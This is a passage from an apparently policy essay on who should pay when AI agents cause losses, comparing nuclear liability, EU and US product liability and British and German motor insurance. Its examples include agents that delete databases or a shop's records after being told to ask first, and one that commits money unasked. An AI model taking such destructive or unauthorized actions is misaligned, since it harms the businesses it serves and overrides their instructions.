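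It is too early to look for such a wave. The government had granted no private licenses by July 2026, according to webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026), because it was still drafting the rules. It published draft rules for consultation in August.

India's experience can't show whether recourse makes nuclear plants safer. The vendors that stayed away built no reactors there, so there is no safety record to compare. Even if they had built a dozen, there would probably have been no serious accidents to study under either law, because such accidents are so rare.

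### The Indian challenge to supplier immunity

A group of academics and former officials, led by the retired civil servant EAS Sarma, has asked India's Supreme Court to strike down parts of the SHANTI Act. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to provisions of the SHANTI Act, 2025* (2026), they want operators and suppliers to be jointly and severally liable. They rely on the polluter-pays principle and the Indian doctrine of absolute liability, which holds hazardous industries strictly liable and allows almost no defenses.

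According to LawBeat's *Plea before Supreme Court challenges Nuclear Energy Law provisions on supplier liability*, the petitioners predict that exempting suppliers will encourage them to "cut corners in safety" to increase their profits. The petitioners also object to the cap, which they put at less than 0.1% of the damage from the accidents at Chernobyl or Fukushima.

The judges have shown some sympathy for the government's position. At a hearing in August, Chief Justice Surya Kant said that Parliament had passed the law to attract investment, according to The Pioneer's *Nuclear liability cap* (2026). But he suggested that a cap on the operator's liability wouldn't stop a court from awarding fair compensation. If the court adopts that view, victims could receive more than the statute allows, though someone would have to pay the difference. The case was still pending in September 2026.

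The petitioners' two complaints call for different remedies. India could address the complaint that victims will get too little by raising the cap or promising public money. Supplier liability more directly addresses the complaint about cutting corners, and is more relevant to AI.

### What immunity does to a supplier's incentives

Michael Faure, Tom Vanden Borre, Michael Trebilcock and Ralph Winter, who study the economics of nuclear liability, have criticized exclusive channeling because it shields suppliers from the cost of their own mistakes. The supplier of the defective valve, for example, could avoid paying for the harm the valve caused.

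Suppose a better valve would cost an extra €1 million and remove a 1 in 10,000 chance, over the life of the plant, of an accident that did €50 billion of damage to other people. The valve is worth having, since it prevents an expected €5 million in losses. But the manufacturer won't pay for any of that damage, so liability gives it no reason to offer the valve.

The operator could still pay the extra €1 million for the better valve. If the law limits its liability to €700 million, the valve saves it an expected €70,000 in damages. An accident would also destroy its plant, and if the plant is worth €5 billion, the valve saves it another €500,000. The total is €570,000, which is less than €1 million, so the operator would buy the cheaper valve.

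The limit on the operator's liability matters as much here as the manufacturer's immunity. If the law had no limit and the operator could afford to pay €10 billion in damages, the better valve would save the operator €1 million in damages and €500,000 for the plant. The operator would then buy the valve, even though the manufacturer was still immune. A well-informed operator that faces most of the cost of an accident can use its contracts to push suppliers to be careful. Exclusive channeling does the most harm when the operator's own liability is small or when it can't tell a good valve from a bad one.

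Defenders of nuclear law reply that insurers and regulators promote safety as supplier liability otherwise would. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that writes this insurance in the United States, employs engineers who inspect the plants it covers. Because it covers every U.S. plant, it can check the others when a fault is found at one. The second layer of coverage gives operators another reason to watch each other, since any of them could owe $158 million per reactor for another operator's accident. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams review how well each plant is run.

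This reply works better for operators than for suppliers. An insurer's inspectors mostly see how an operator runs its plant, not how a manufacturer tests its valves. The insurer's stake is also limited, to a maximum of $500 million per site according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*. Under the Paris Convention, the insurer can't sue a careless manufacturer after paying a claim unless the contracts provide for it. It can normally only charge the operator more or insist on changes at the plant, and hope that the operator puts pressure on the manufacturer.

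Regulation is the better answer to the worry that suppliers who can't be sued will be careless. Regulators must approve a reactor's design before anyone can run the reactor, and they can shut down every plant that uses a part they find dangerous. World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* reports that India's draft rules require a foreign design to have approval from the regulator in its country of origin and to be already operating somewhere. A vendor that can't be sued for a bad design will still struggle to sell one under these rules. If regulators do their job well, supplier liability may not add much.

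### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

Nuclear law rests on the assumption that the operator is in the best position to keep its plant safe. A nuclear operator does have a lot of control, because it runs a known installation at a fixed site with its own trained staff. A business that deploys an AI agent has much less, because only the developer can retrain the model. Reactor designers also have some influence over safety at many sites, since several plants can use one design. But the United States has only about a hundred reactors, and a regulator oversees each one. If a thousand businesses run agents on the same model and the developer has no reason to fix a fault in it, each business will have to guard against that fault separately.

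Nuclear operators also need a license, so a public authority knows who they are and can check their insurance before a plant starts up, whereas anyone can deploy an AI agent, including a freelance accountant who runs an open model for clients. If the accountant's agent causes a $1 million loss and the accountant has no insurance, the victim may recover very little despite having a clear claim. Governments could require insurance for businesses that deploy agents with access to other people's money or records, but enforcing this would be much harder than checking the insurance of a few dozen power companies.

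A nuclear operator is also far better informed about what it buys than the broker is. It employs engineers who can examine a design, demand test results and negotiate a contract with the manufacturer. It can therefore use the Paris Convention's exception for contractual recourse by insisting on a recourse clause for any part that worries it. The broker has to accept the developer's standard terms, so a rule that allows recourse only by contract would not improve its position.

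Finally, most agent accidents are much too small to need these rules. The Paris Convention applies only to exceptional risks that ordinary liability law can't handle. It excludes radioisotopes in use in hospitals and industry because, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's commentary, insurers already covered them in the ordinary course of business and a catastrophe was unlikely. The shop's $1 million loss would not qualify either. An AI accident could be much larger, though, and Cristian Trout has proposed using the nuclear model to channel claims for the worst ones to developers instead of deployers.

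### Which half of the proposal nuclear law supports

Nuclear law is a strong precedent for making a designated firm pay the victim first. But it combines that rule with compulsory insurance and, in countries party to the Paris Convention, a promise of public money if the insurance fails. A legislature that copied only that rule would leave out the provisions that ensure the victim is paid.

Nuclear law does not support the other half of the deployer proposal, the liable party's right to recover from its suppliers. The Paris Convention bars most recourse, the American system makes it largely unnecessary, and India abandoned its broader right of recourse after fifteen years. Giving deployers strong recourse against developers therefore needs a different justification.

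But the objections to recourse in nuclear power are much weaker for ordinary agent accidents. A vendor that sells one reactor faces a tiny chance of an enormous bill, which it can neither predict nor easily insure. A developer that owes 40% of the thousand businesses' losses can expect to pay about $4 million a year. If the losses are independent, more than sixteen will occur in only about 3% of years, so the bill will rarely exceed $6.4 million. The developer can include that in its prices, and it has little reason to leave the market.

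The losses might not be independent. A faulty update could make hundreds of agents delete records in the same week, and the developer would then face the kind of liability that deterred vendors from India. A single accident could put a small fine-tuner in financial trouble. These risks are a reason to cap what a supplier can owe through recourse, both per accident and for all the accidents that result from one fault, but not a good reason to follow the Paris Convention and let the supplier pay nothing.

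## Product liability: claims against the maker and its suppliers

Unlike nuclear law, which protects a plant's suppliers from victims' claims, product liability lets someone hurt by a defective product sue the firm that made it or the firm that made the faulty part. The victim doesn't need to prove carelessness or have a contract with either firm. A business that only used the product isn't liable under these rules.

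Under product liability, the shop would sue the fine-tuner or the developer, rather than the broker as under the deployer proposal, and would get nothing until it had shown that the agent was defective. The investigation would be much the same as the one the broker would need to seek recourse, but the shop would have to start it and wait for the result.

### When an agent's misbehavior is a defect

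Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the particular victim or maker expected. Courts consider how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, whether it can continue to learn, and how other connected products may affect it. A warning cannot make an unsafe product safe. An older product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

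The test for a defect concerns safety, not performance. Bertolini gives the example of a computer that won't turn on, which is useless but harms nobody. An agent may be defective if it wipes the shop's records while trying to clear the broker's expired bookings, but not if it merely fails to clear them. He expects this distinction to exclude many AI accidents from product liability. He also points out that the more uses a product has, the harder it is to say in advance what people may expect of it, which is a serious problem for a general-purpose model.

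The shop has a fairly strong argument, because people can surely expect an agent to ask before deleting things if someone has told it to ask. The directive's preamble also supports holding makers liable when they design a product that can develop unexpected behavior and that behavior causes harm. If the broker had instead told the agent to delete everything more than ninety days old, the shop would have to argue that a safe agent would have questioned the order. If a dishonest employee had ordered the deletion, the question would be whether a safe agent would have refused. If so, the maker couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the employee.

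But a single accident doesn't prove a defect. Each of the thousand businesses has a 1% chance of such an accident per year, and a court might decide that this is as safe as anyone can expect, particularly if human clerks do worse. The developer would then owe nothing for the ten yearly losses, and product liability would give it no reason to halve the risk. Another court might decide that an agent should never override a clear instruction, and the developer could face claims for all ten. A strictly liable deployer pays in either case, so its incentive to reduce the risk doesn't depend on how courts define a defect.

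### Which firms the directive makes liable

The directive applies to products that come onto the market or into service after December 9, 2026, and leaves older ones under a 1985 law. Each member state must pass its own version, which generally can't be stricter or milder than the directive. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, but as of December 4 Austria's parliament had not yet received a government bill.

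Software now counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. The preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive defines "component" broadly enough to include a foundation model that forms part of such a system. The table shows how the rules would probably apply if the fine-tuner sold the freight agent under its own name.

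| Firm | Position under the directive | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner | Manufacturer of the agent, also liable for defective components it built in | The agent was as safe as people could expect |
| Developer | Manufacturer of a component, the model | The fault lay in the agent's design or in the fine-tuner's instructions |
| Tool provider | Manufacturer of a component, if the fine-tuner built in or authorized the tool | The tool worked properly |
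| Broker | Not liable, unless it substantially modified the agent | It only used the product |

A firm that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it hadn't changed. This defense makes sense for a refurbished machine, but fine-tuning can slightly alter numbers throughout a model, so it may be impossible to identify an unaffected part.

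Makers also have a "development risk" defense, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. After the PocketOS and Replit incidents, a developer could hardly argue that nobody knew agents might delete databases. But the defense might succeed if the model had a hidden tendency that no existing test could reveal. The victim would then have no product claim for the kind of failure that alignment researchers find hardest to prevent.

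The development risk defense gets weaker over time if the developer hosts the model. The directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, and the relevant knowledge includes what people learn during that period. The developer is also liable for a defect that one of its updates introduces, and for failing to supply an update that safety requires. Some countries already reject the defense and may keep doing so, and others may remove it for particular kinds of product.

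### Joint liability and the small firm's waiver

Suppose the storage the agent wiped also held a customer's family photographs, and recovering them costs $5,000. If the model was defective and made the agent defective, the customer can demand the full $5,000 from either the fine-tuner or the developer. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the customer, and national law can't cap the amount.

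A firm that has paid can then seek recourse from the other liable firms under national law. But if the tool provider is a small software company, with fewer than fifty staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, the fine-tuner can agree in advance not to seek recourse from it. The staff and turnover of linked firms count too, so a large company can't use a small subsidiary to qualify.

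The directive's drafters wanted to encourage innovation by small firms and reasoned that the customer would be paid anyway. But if the tool provider's careless design destroyed the photographs, the fine-tuner would bear the whole $5,000 unless the customer sued the tool provider directly. A waiver therefore weakens the small firm's reason to be careful.

It is less clear whether a large developer can obtain the same waiver through its standard terms. A fine-tuner could argue that the exception for small firms would be pointless if every supplier could obtain a waiver. The developer would reply that the directive lets national law govern recourse, and that national law often allows two businesses to agree on such a waiver.

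### Help with proof

The customer with the lost photographs would have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

A court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, and the preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An agent that wipes a block of storage after being told to ask first seems fairly similar. Even if the malfunction isn't obvious, the court must presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely, so the customer doesn't have to explain how the model works. The developer can rebut these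 presumptions, for instance by testing the model and showing that it almost never behaves this way.

Bertolini thinks these are procedural fixes to a rule that was wrong from the start, because the victim's claim still depends on a defect. Under the old directive, claimants won no more than 60% of cases, mainly because defects and causes were hard to prove. The new presumptions should raise that figure. But somebody who has lost $5,000 still has to sue a software company and expect it to hire experts, while a strict liability claim against the broker would require only the logs and the recovery bill.

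### What the directive leaves out

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury or medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Private photographs | Yes, unless the owner can restore them for free |
| A laptop used for both work and private life | Yes |
| Work files on that laptop | No |
| The shop's order and stock records | No |
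| The shop's missed sales | No |
| Money that an agent spends or sends by mistake | No |

The shop would therefore recover none of its $1 million, however defective the model was. If it is a company, it has no claim at all. If it belongs to a sole trader, the owner can claim as a natural person, but not for these losses, because the records are professional data and the missed sales result from losing them.

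The directive also excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury or from covered damage to property or data. The 24,000 francs that an agent committed to a sponsorship in Davos would be such a loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same gap in banking, where JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses. Privacy violations and discrimination don't trigger liability under the directive either. PocketOS and Hugging Face couldn't have used it because they are companies. The directive was written for products that injure people and damage their belongings, but agents mostly move money and edit business data.

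The directive leaves contract and negligence claims intact, so they may fill the gap. In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates how firms develop and use AI, and wouldn't compensate the shop.

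### Can the deployer take over the victim's claim?

Suppose a channeling statute makes the broker pay the customer $5,000 for the photographs. The directive gives a right of recourse only to "economic operators", such as manufacturers, importers and distributors. The broker isn't one, so it can't use that right.

The broker may have another route, because the directive lets someone who has taken over an injured person's rights, by law or by contract, bring that person's claim. A channeling statute could transfer the customer's claim to the broker when the broker pays, or the broker could ask the customer to sign it over. The broker could then sue the developer and use the rules on disclosure and presumptions.

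This might also get around the developer's liability cap. The cap limits what the broker can recover on its own claims, but the broker would be asserting the customer's right, and no contract can limit the developer's liability to the customer. The developer would probably respond that the broker had promised not to claim more than a year's fees, no matter whose right it was asserting. A legislature should settle this point explicitly, since the broker's recourse could depend on it.

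None of this helps with the $1 million, because the broker can take over only a claim that the shop has, and the shop has none under the directive. So a European channeling statute that covered business losses would need to create its own right of recourse.

The directive also prevents member states from adopting exclusive channeling, which would take away the customer's claim against the developer. National law can't exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. But the directive leaves room for national rules that make operators strictly liable, so a country could probably require the broker to pay first.

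### American sellers and the component-parts rule

In the United States, strict product liability traditionally applies to every commercial seller in the chain. Someone hurt by an exploding bottle can sue the supermarket, even if it could not have noticed the flaw, and the supermarket can then seek indemnity from the bottler. Texas goes further and requires manufacturers to cover an innocent seller's losses and legal costs. The proposal for AI deployers is similar in that the firm nearest to the victim pays first and then recovers from the maker.

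Many states have since moved in the other direction and release an innocent seller from the case if the victim can sue a solvent manufacturer. In any event, the broker isn't a seller, because it uses the agent in its own business and never sold the shop anything. The shop would therefore have to claim against the fine-tuner or the developer.

Unlike the European directive, American law doesn't exclude business property, but the shop could still lose if the court treated its deleted records as a purely financial loss or didn't consider the agent a product.

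The developer could also rely on the component-parts rule. Galasso and Luo (2019) explain in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that a supplier isn't liable for a finished product unless its component was itself defective or integrating it caused the harm. In the second case, courts generally also require that the supplier substantially participated in the integration. A company that sells ordinary screws isn't responsible for a chair that collapses because the furniture maker used too few of them. A firm that supplies many industries can't be expected to understand every product its customers make.

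This reasoning applies to a developer whose model was sound but whose customer built an agent without sensible approval steps. It doesn't apply if the model tends to ignore instructions, because the component is then defective. The shop would again have to separate the model's contribution from the fine-tuning's, which is the hardest part of the case.

The rule may also discourage developers from giving useful help. A developer that sends engineers to design the approval steps in a customer's agent is participating in the integration, so it takes on more legal risk than one that does not help.

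### How the court treated Google in *Garcia*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested the component-parts rule on a language model. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had worked on language models. Google said it had not designed or managed the app.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

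The judge decided only whether the claims could continue if the allegations were true. No jury examined what Google had done, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The ruling shows that a model supplier can't count on the component-parts rule to end a case early. But a developer that only sells access to its model under standard terms has a better defense than Google had, because Garcia alleged an unusually close relationship between the two companies.

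### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*), which would create a federal product liability claim for AI. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Only the last of these resembles traditional strict liability.

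The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI product for their own purposes or someone else's, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, and this clearly includes the broker. But PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* explains that deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. Even then, a deployer could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

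The bill is almost the reverse of the deployer proposal, since it makes the developer liable first and the deployer mostly a backup. The shop would have to prove its case against the developer, and the broker would face little risk of liability under the bill even if it had given the agent far too much access. The broker might still be liable under state negligence law, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

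The bill has two advantages for the shop over the European directive. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", so it isn't limited to private individuals. It would also restrict "unconscionable" limits on liability. If courts applied that restriction to a $20,000 cap on a $1 million loss, it would also help deployers that seek recourse.

PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill only as introduced, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), has similar provisions. More recently, several senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

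### Does product liability make products safer?

Bertolini doubts that letting victims sue developers would make developers build safer models, which is the main reason to allow such suits. He argues that product liability has had no measurable effect on investment in safety, and that companies invest because of reputation and safety regulation instead. Lawsuits are slow and uncertain, whereas Boeing's share price fell as soon as the public learned of the second 737 MAX crash.

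He also compares litigation rates. Courts in twenty-five European countries heard only 798 product liability cases between 2000 and 2016, while Americans bring tens of thousands every year. Since American products aren't obviously much safer, he concludes that litigation and safety are unrelated. But many manufacturers sell the same products on both continents. If American lawsuits led a company to redesign a product for everyone, Europeans would get the safer version without suing, so the comparison doesn't rule out that litigation improves safety.

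Bertolini's main empirical example is a 1994 US law that exempted makers of small aircraft from product liability once a plane was eighteen years old. He cites a study of this law, Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), as showing that the number of accidents didn't change. But the study found that a plane became less likely to have an accident once it passed the age limit. The reduction was about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

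The manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and could no longer change them, so the study measured the response of owners and pilots, who seem to have taken more care once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. The result therefore doesn't show whether liability improves the design of new planes. It is better evidence that the broker would become careless if the developer always paid. That is a good reason to leave deployers with part of the bill, but it doesn't justify leaving the bill with the shop, which can't control the agent.

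Liability can also make people less safe by raising prices. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that liability expenses for small aircraft rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that this cut sales of new planes by 90%, and that the resulting older fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. The higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which are more dangerous. Other factors, including the recession of the early 1980s, also reduced sales, so 90% may overstate the effect of liability. But businesses could similarly switch to a free and less reliable AI model if liability made a well-tested one too expensive.

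Other research does find that liability changes what companies develop. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore in which large American firms with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. This is a correlation, and riskier industries may simply do more research. Galasso and Luo provide more direct evidence in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, which found that lawsuits over medical devices appear to lead firms to develop safer devices.

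So Bertolini is wrong to treat the question as settled, although few studies show that product liability has reduced accidents. His argument about reputation is also weaker for AI agents than for airliners. Plane crashes are widely reported, but if an agent deletes a shop's records, the dispute may end in private arbitration. The shop also didn't choose the model, so it can't punish the developer by switching to another one.

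### When suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

The best evidence that liability can drive suppliers out of a market comes from medical implants. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants, but its implants began to break up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, and patients instead sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied one of the materials.

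Galasso and Luo report that 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from supplying it. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced a similar wave of claims.

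DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Many of those that remained wanted indemnities from their customers and proof that the customers had enough insurance or other assets to honor them.

The researchers use a simple model to explain why a supplier might leave the market instead of raising its price. Suppose the most that each customer would pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between zero and $1, and the material costs nothing to make. With no liability, the supplier earns the most by charging 50 cents and selling to half of the customers. If each sale carries an expected liability cost of *l* dollars, the most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2 dollars. A liability cost of 40 cents raises the price to 70 cents, and only 30% of customers buy. If the liability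 cost exceeds $1, the supplier would lose money at any price a customer would pay, so it stops selling.

Galasso and Luo measured the effect on implant makers by comparing American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, where innovation might have fallen simply because the products had failed. The two groups of patents followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices.

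The study found no significant drop in implant procedures, so there is little sign that frightened patients reduced demand. American firms' patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. Applications to market high-risk implants fell as well. Patents for the polymers didn't decline, probably because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

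Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It protects a supplier of implant materials as long as the materials aren't defective and the supplier takes no part in designing, testing or producing the implant. By about 2016, suppliers had invoked the law in five cases and won all of them. Implant patents recovered over the four or five years after the law passed. The recovery is weaker evidence than the original decline, because implant makers were also finding new suppliers and offering the old ones better indemnities.

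The study doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off. Galasso and Luo value the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but that figure doesn't fully account for injuries those devices might have caused. Patent counts also don't separate safe implants from ones like Vitek's.

They suggest that AI is prone to the same problem, since a few large suppliers serve many small firms that could go bankrupt. But the developer's liability in the freight case is much less daunting. If the thousand businesses each pay the developer $20,000 a year, its $4 million share of their losses is a fifth of what it earns from them. In a line of work with ten times as many accidents, its share would be $40 million, and it might well refuse to serve those customers, much as foreign reactor vendors stayed out of India.

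Developers are also more closely involved in the harm than DuPont was. DuPont sold a general-purpose material and told implant makers to rely on their own medical judgment, while developers train and market their models to act as agents. Copying the 1998 law for AI would therefore protect developers from claims about badly designed agents but not from claims about defective models.

The component-parts rule already favored DuPont, but the company still spent $40 million. It became a target because Vitek couldn't pay. If Vitek had carried enough insurance, patients would have had much less reason to sue a company that had supplied five cents' worth of material. Compulsory insurance for deployers could therefore protect careful developers as well as victims.

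## Vehicle insurance: the insurer pays first and then pursues the maker

Motor insurance is the closest working model of the deployer proposal. Most countries require people to insure any car they use on the road, so someone hit by a car can usually expect payment even if the driver has no money. Britain has extended this system to self-driving cars. The car's insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

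### How the British rule works

Someone injured by an ordinary car claims that the driver was careless, and the driver's insurer pays. A self-driving car may have no driver to blame, a gap that Parliament filled with the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*.

Suppose a car that is driving itself hits a cyclist and causes £200,000 of harm. Under section 2 of the Act, the car's insurer owes the cyclist the full amount. The cyclist has to prove that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. If the cyclist was 25% to blame, the insurer owes £150,000. The person in the driving seat can also claim for injuries, unless the accident happened entirely because they carelessly let the car drive itself at the wrong time.

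The channeling is non-exclusive, because the cyclist keeps any claim against the manufacturer. Goudkamp's *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* explains why Parliament didn't leave victims with only that claim. Victims might struggle to identify the responsible company in a corporate group, the company might be overseas, and product liability claims in the UK are expensive and rarely succeed.

Under section 5, once the insurer and the cyclist have settled the amount, anyone else liable to the cyclist has the same liability to the insurer. If defective software made the manufacturer liable to the cyclist for £200,000, the insurer can collect that sum. The insurer has two years to bring the claim, and it must give the cyclist anything it recovers beyond what it paid. If it paid £200,000 and recovers £250,000, it owes the cyclist £50,000.

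The insurer avoids one of the freight broker's main problems, which is that the developer's standard terms cap what the broker can recover. The insurer has the same claim against the manufacturer as the cyclist has, and the cyclist never signed a contract with the manufacturer, so a liability cap in the car's sales contract shouldn't limit the insurer's claim.

But section 5 doesn't make the manufacturer liable for anything new. If the car was as safe as people could expect and the manufacturer was careful, the insurer bears the whole loss.

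The Act also covers only death, injury and damage to property. As Goudkamp points out, it excludes purely financial loss. An Act with the same terms for AI agents wouldn't cover the shop's missed sales and might not cover the deleted records.

### Missed updates and altered software

Under Section 4, an insurer may refuse to pay an insured person who changed the car's software in a way the policy prohibits, or who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

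The insurer can't use either exception against the cyclist. It must pay the cyclist in full, and can then recover the money from whoever altered the software or missed the update, as far as the policy allows.

This would be a good rule for AI agents. If the broker's policy prohibited unapproved fine-tuning, but the broker had the model retrained anyway, the insurer would still pay the shop and then bill the broker. The shop had no way of knowing what the broker had done to the model, so it makes little sense for its compensation to depend on that.

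The exception may be hard to prove. The actuaries' professional body, IFoA (2021), warned that insurers could struggle to show that an alteration or missed update directly caused an accident, particularly if manufacturers could see data that insurers could not. With a hosted model, the developer usually installs updates, so a missed update would rarely be the broker's fault. The exception would matter more for businesses that run their own copies of open-weight models.

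### What the 2024 Act adds, and what is in force

The 2018 Act applies only to vehicles on a list kept by the transport minister. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will replace the list with an authorization process. It will also treat a car as driving itself whenever an authorized self-driving feature is engaged. That should reduce arguments about who was in control during handovers between car and driver, a problem Goudkamp identified in the 2018 Act's wording.

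Every authorized vehicle must have an "authorized self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping it safe throughout its life. This firm must be of good financial standing, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026). Insurers will therefore have an identifiable company to pursue, though it won't automatically be liable to them. A vehicle with no one on board who can take over, such as a robotaxi, also needs a licensed operator.

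The government will be able to act against these firms itself. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the minister can issue a "redress notice" when a firm has broken a regulatory requirement and road users have suffered loss, damage or annoyance.

Much of this is still to come. The table combines dates from Simmons & Simmons' article and the law firm's *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

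| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays first and then recovers (2018 Act) | In force since April 2021 |
| Permits for automated taxi and bus services (2024 Act) | In force since May 15, 2026 |
| Limits on marketing cars as "self-driving" (2024 Act) | In force from January 7, 2027 |
| Authorization, operator licensing and most enforcement powers (2024 Act) | Expected in the second half of 2027 |

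The insurer rule had no cars to apply to in its first five years in force. In May 2026, the government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still listed no vehicles. According to an article on Mondaq, applications for a pilot scheme of self-driving taxis and buses opened that month, and its vehicles must be on the list. They will probably be the first real test of the rule.

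### The German keeper

Germany reaches a similar result by making the vehicle's keeper strictly liable. The keeper, usually the owner, is whoever controls the car and runs it for their own benefit. If the car injures someone or damages property, the keeper has to pay unless an overwhelming outside event caused the harm. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, which can then take over the keeper's rights against the manufacturer.

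German law applies this rule to ordinary cars too, so a cyclist hit in Berlin doesn't need to know whether a person or a computer was driving. In Britain, the cyclist has an easy claim if the computer was driving but generally has to prove carelessness if a person was. Goudkamp finds it odd that a pedestrian's rights should depend on which kind of car hits them. Germany does distinguish between the two in its caps on strict liability for death or injury, which are €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm.

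For AI agents, the German rule is the better model. Britain makes the insurer liable, so its rule works only if the car is insured. If someone illegally uses an uninsured self-driving car, section 2 gives the victim nobody to claim from. For ordinary cars, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, an industry body, compensates victims of uninsured drivers. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (Department for Transport, 2025) says the government is working with the bureau on a similar arrangement for self-driving cars.

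Businesses that deploy AI agents don't generally have to insure them, and no such body pays claims on their behalf. A rule modeled on German law would make the broker liable whether or not it was insured. If it was, the shop could claim directly from its insurer.

### Why an insurer may be better at recourse than a business

An insurer that covered all one thousand businesses would pool about ten losses a year. If it recovered the developer's 40% share in half of these cases, it would collect $2 million a year. That would easily pay for an expert to test the model once, and the insurer could use the results in every claim.

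Insurers have pursued manufacturers this way over household goods. Claims Journal (2012) quotes a lawyer who brought about 7,000 claims over washing machine hoses on behalf of 27 insurers. Few people would sue over one burst hose, but the lawyer could show that all the hoses had the same defect. The manufacturers tried to split the claims by jurisdiction, presumably because separate claims would have been harder to afford.

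Car insurers have also paid claims and then pursued the maker. When Toyota recalled vehicles in 2010, Allstate told the company that it had claims it attributed to a suspected product defect, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2010). Allstate had 17.7 million motor policyholders, so it had a far better chance of spotting a pattern than any one of them.

An insurer may also put pressure on a manufacturer without going to court, by charging more to insure cars that run on one company's software or by refusing to insure them. A manufacturer whose cars are expensive to insure will lose sales, so it has a reason to contribute to the insurer's losses or fix the fault. The broker has less leverage because it can only threaten to cancel a $20,000 contract.

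The insurer loses some of these advantages if it merely takes over the broker's rights, because the developer's cap then applies to it too. To be an effective claimant, the insurer needs a right like the one in section 5.

### Why it may not sue

Many motor claims are too small to justify pursuing the maker. If a faulty parking system causes a £3,000 dent and an engineer's report costs £10,000, the insurer will pay for the dent without trying to recover the money. It might pool such claims, but first it has to notice that they have the same cause.

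A 2017 claims guide from ICBC, British Columbia's public motor insurer, describes how staff handled suspected defects. They checked whether the manufacturer or the government had announced a recall. If there was no recall, they processed the claim under the customer's own policy and left the customer to pursue the manufacturer. This may be a sensible way to save money, but it means the insurer acts mainly on defects that somebody else has already found, and AI models have no comparable recall system.

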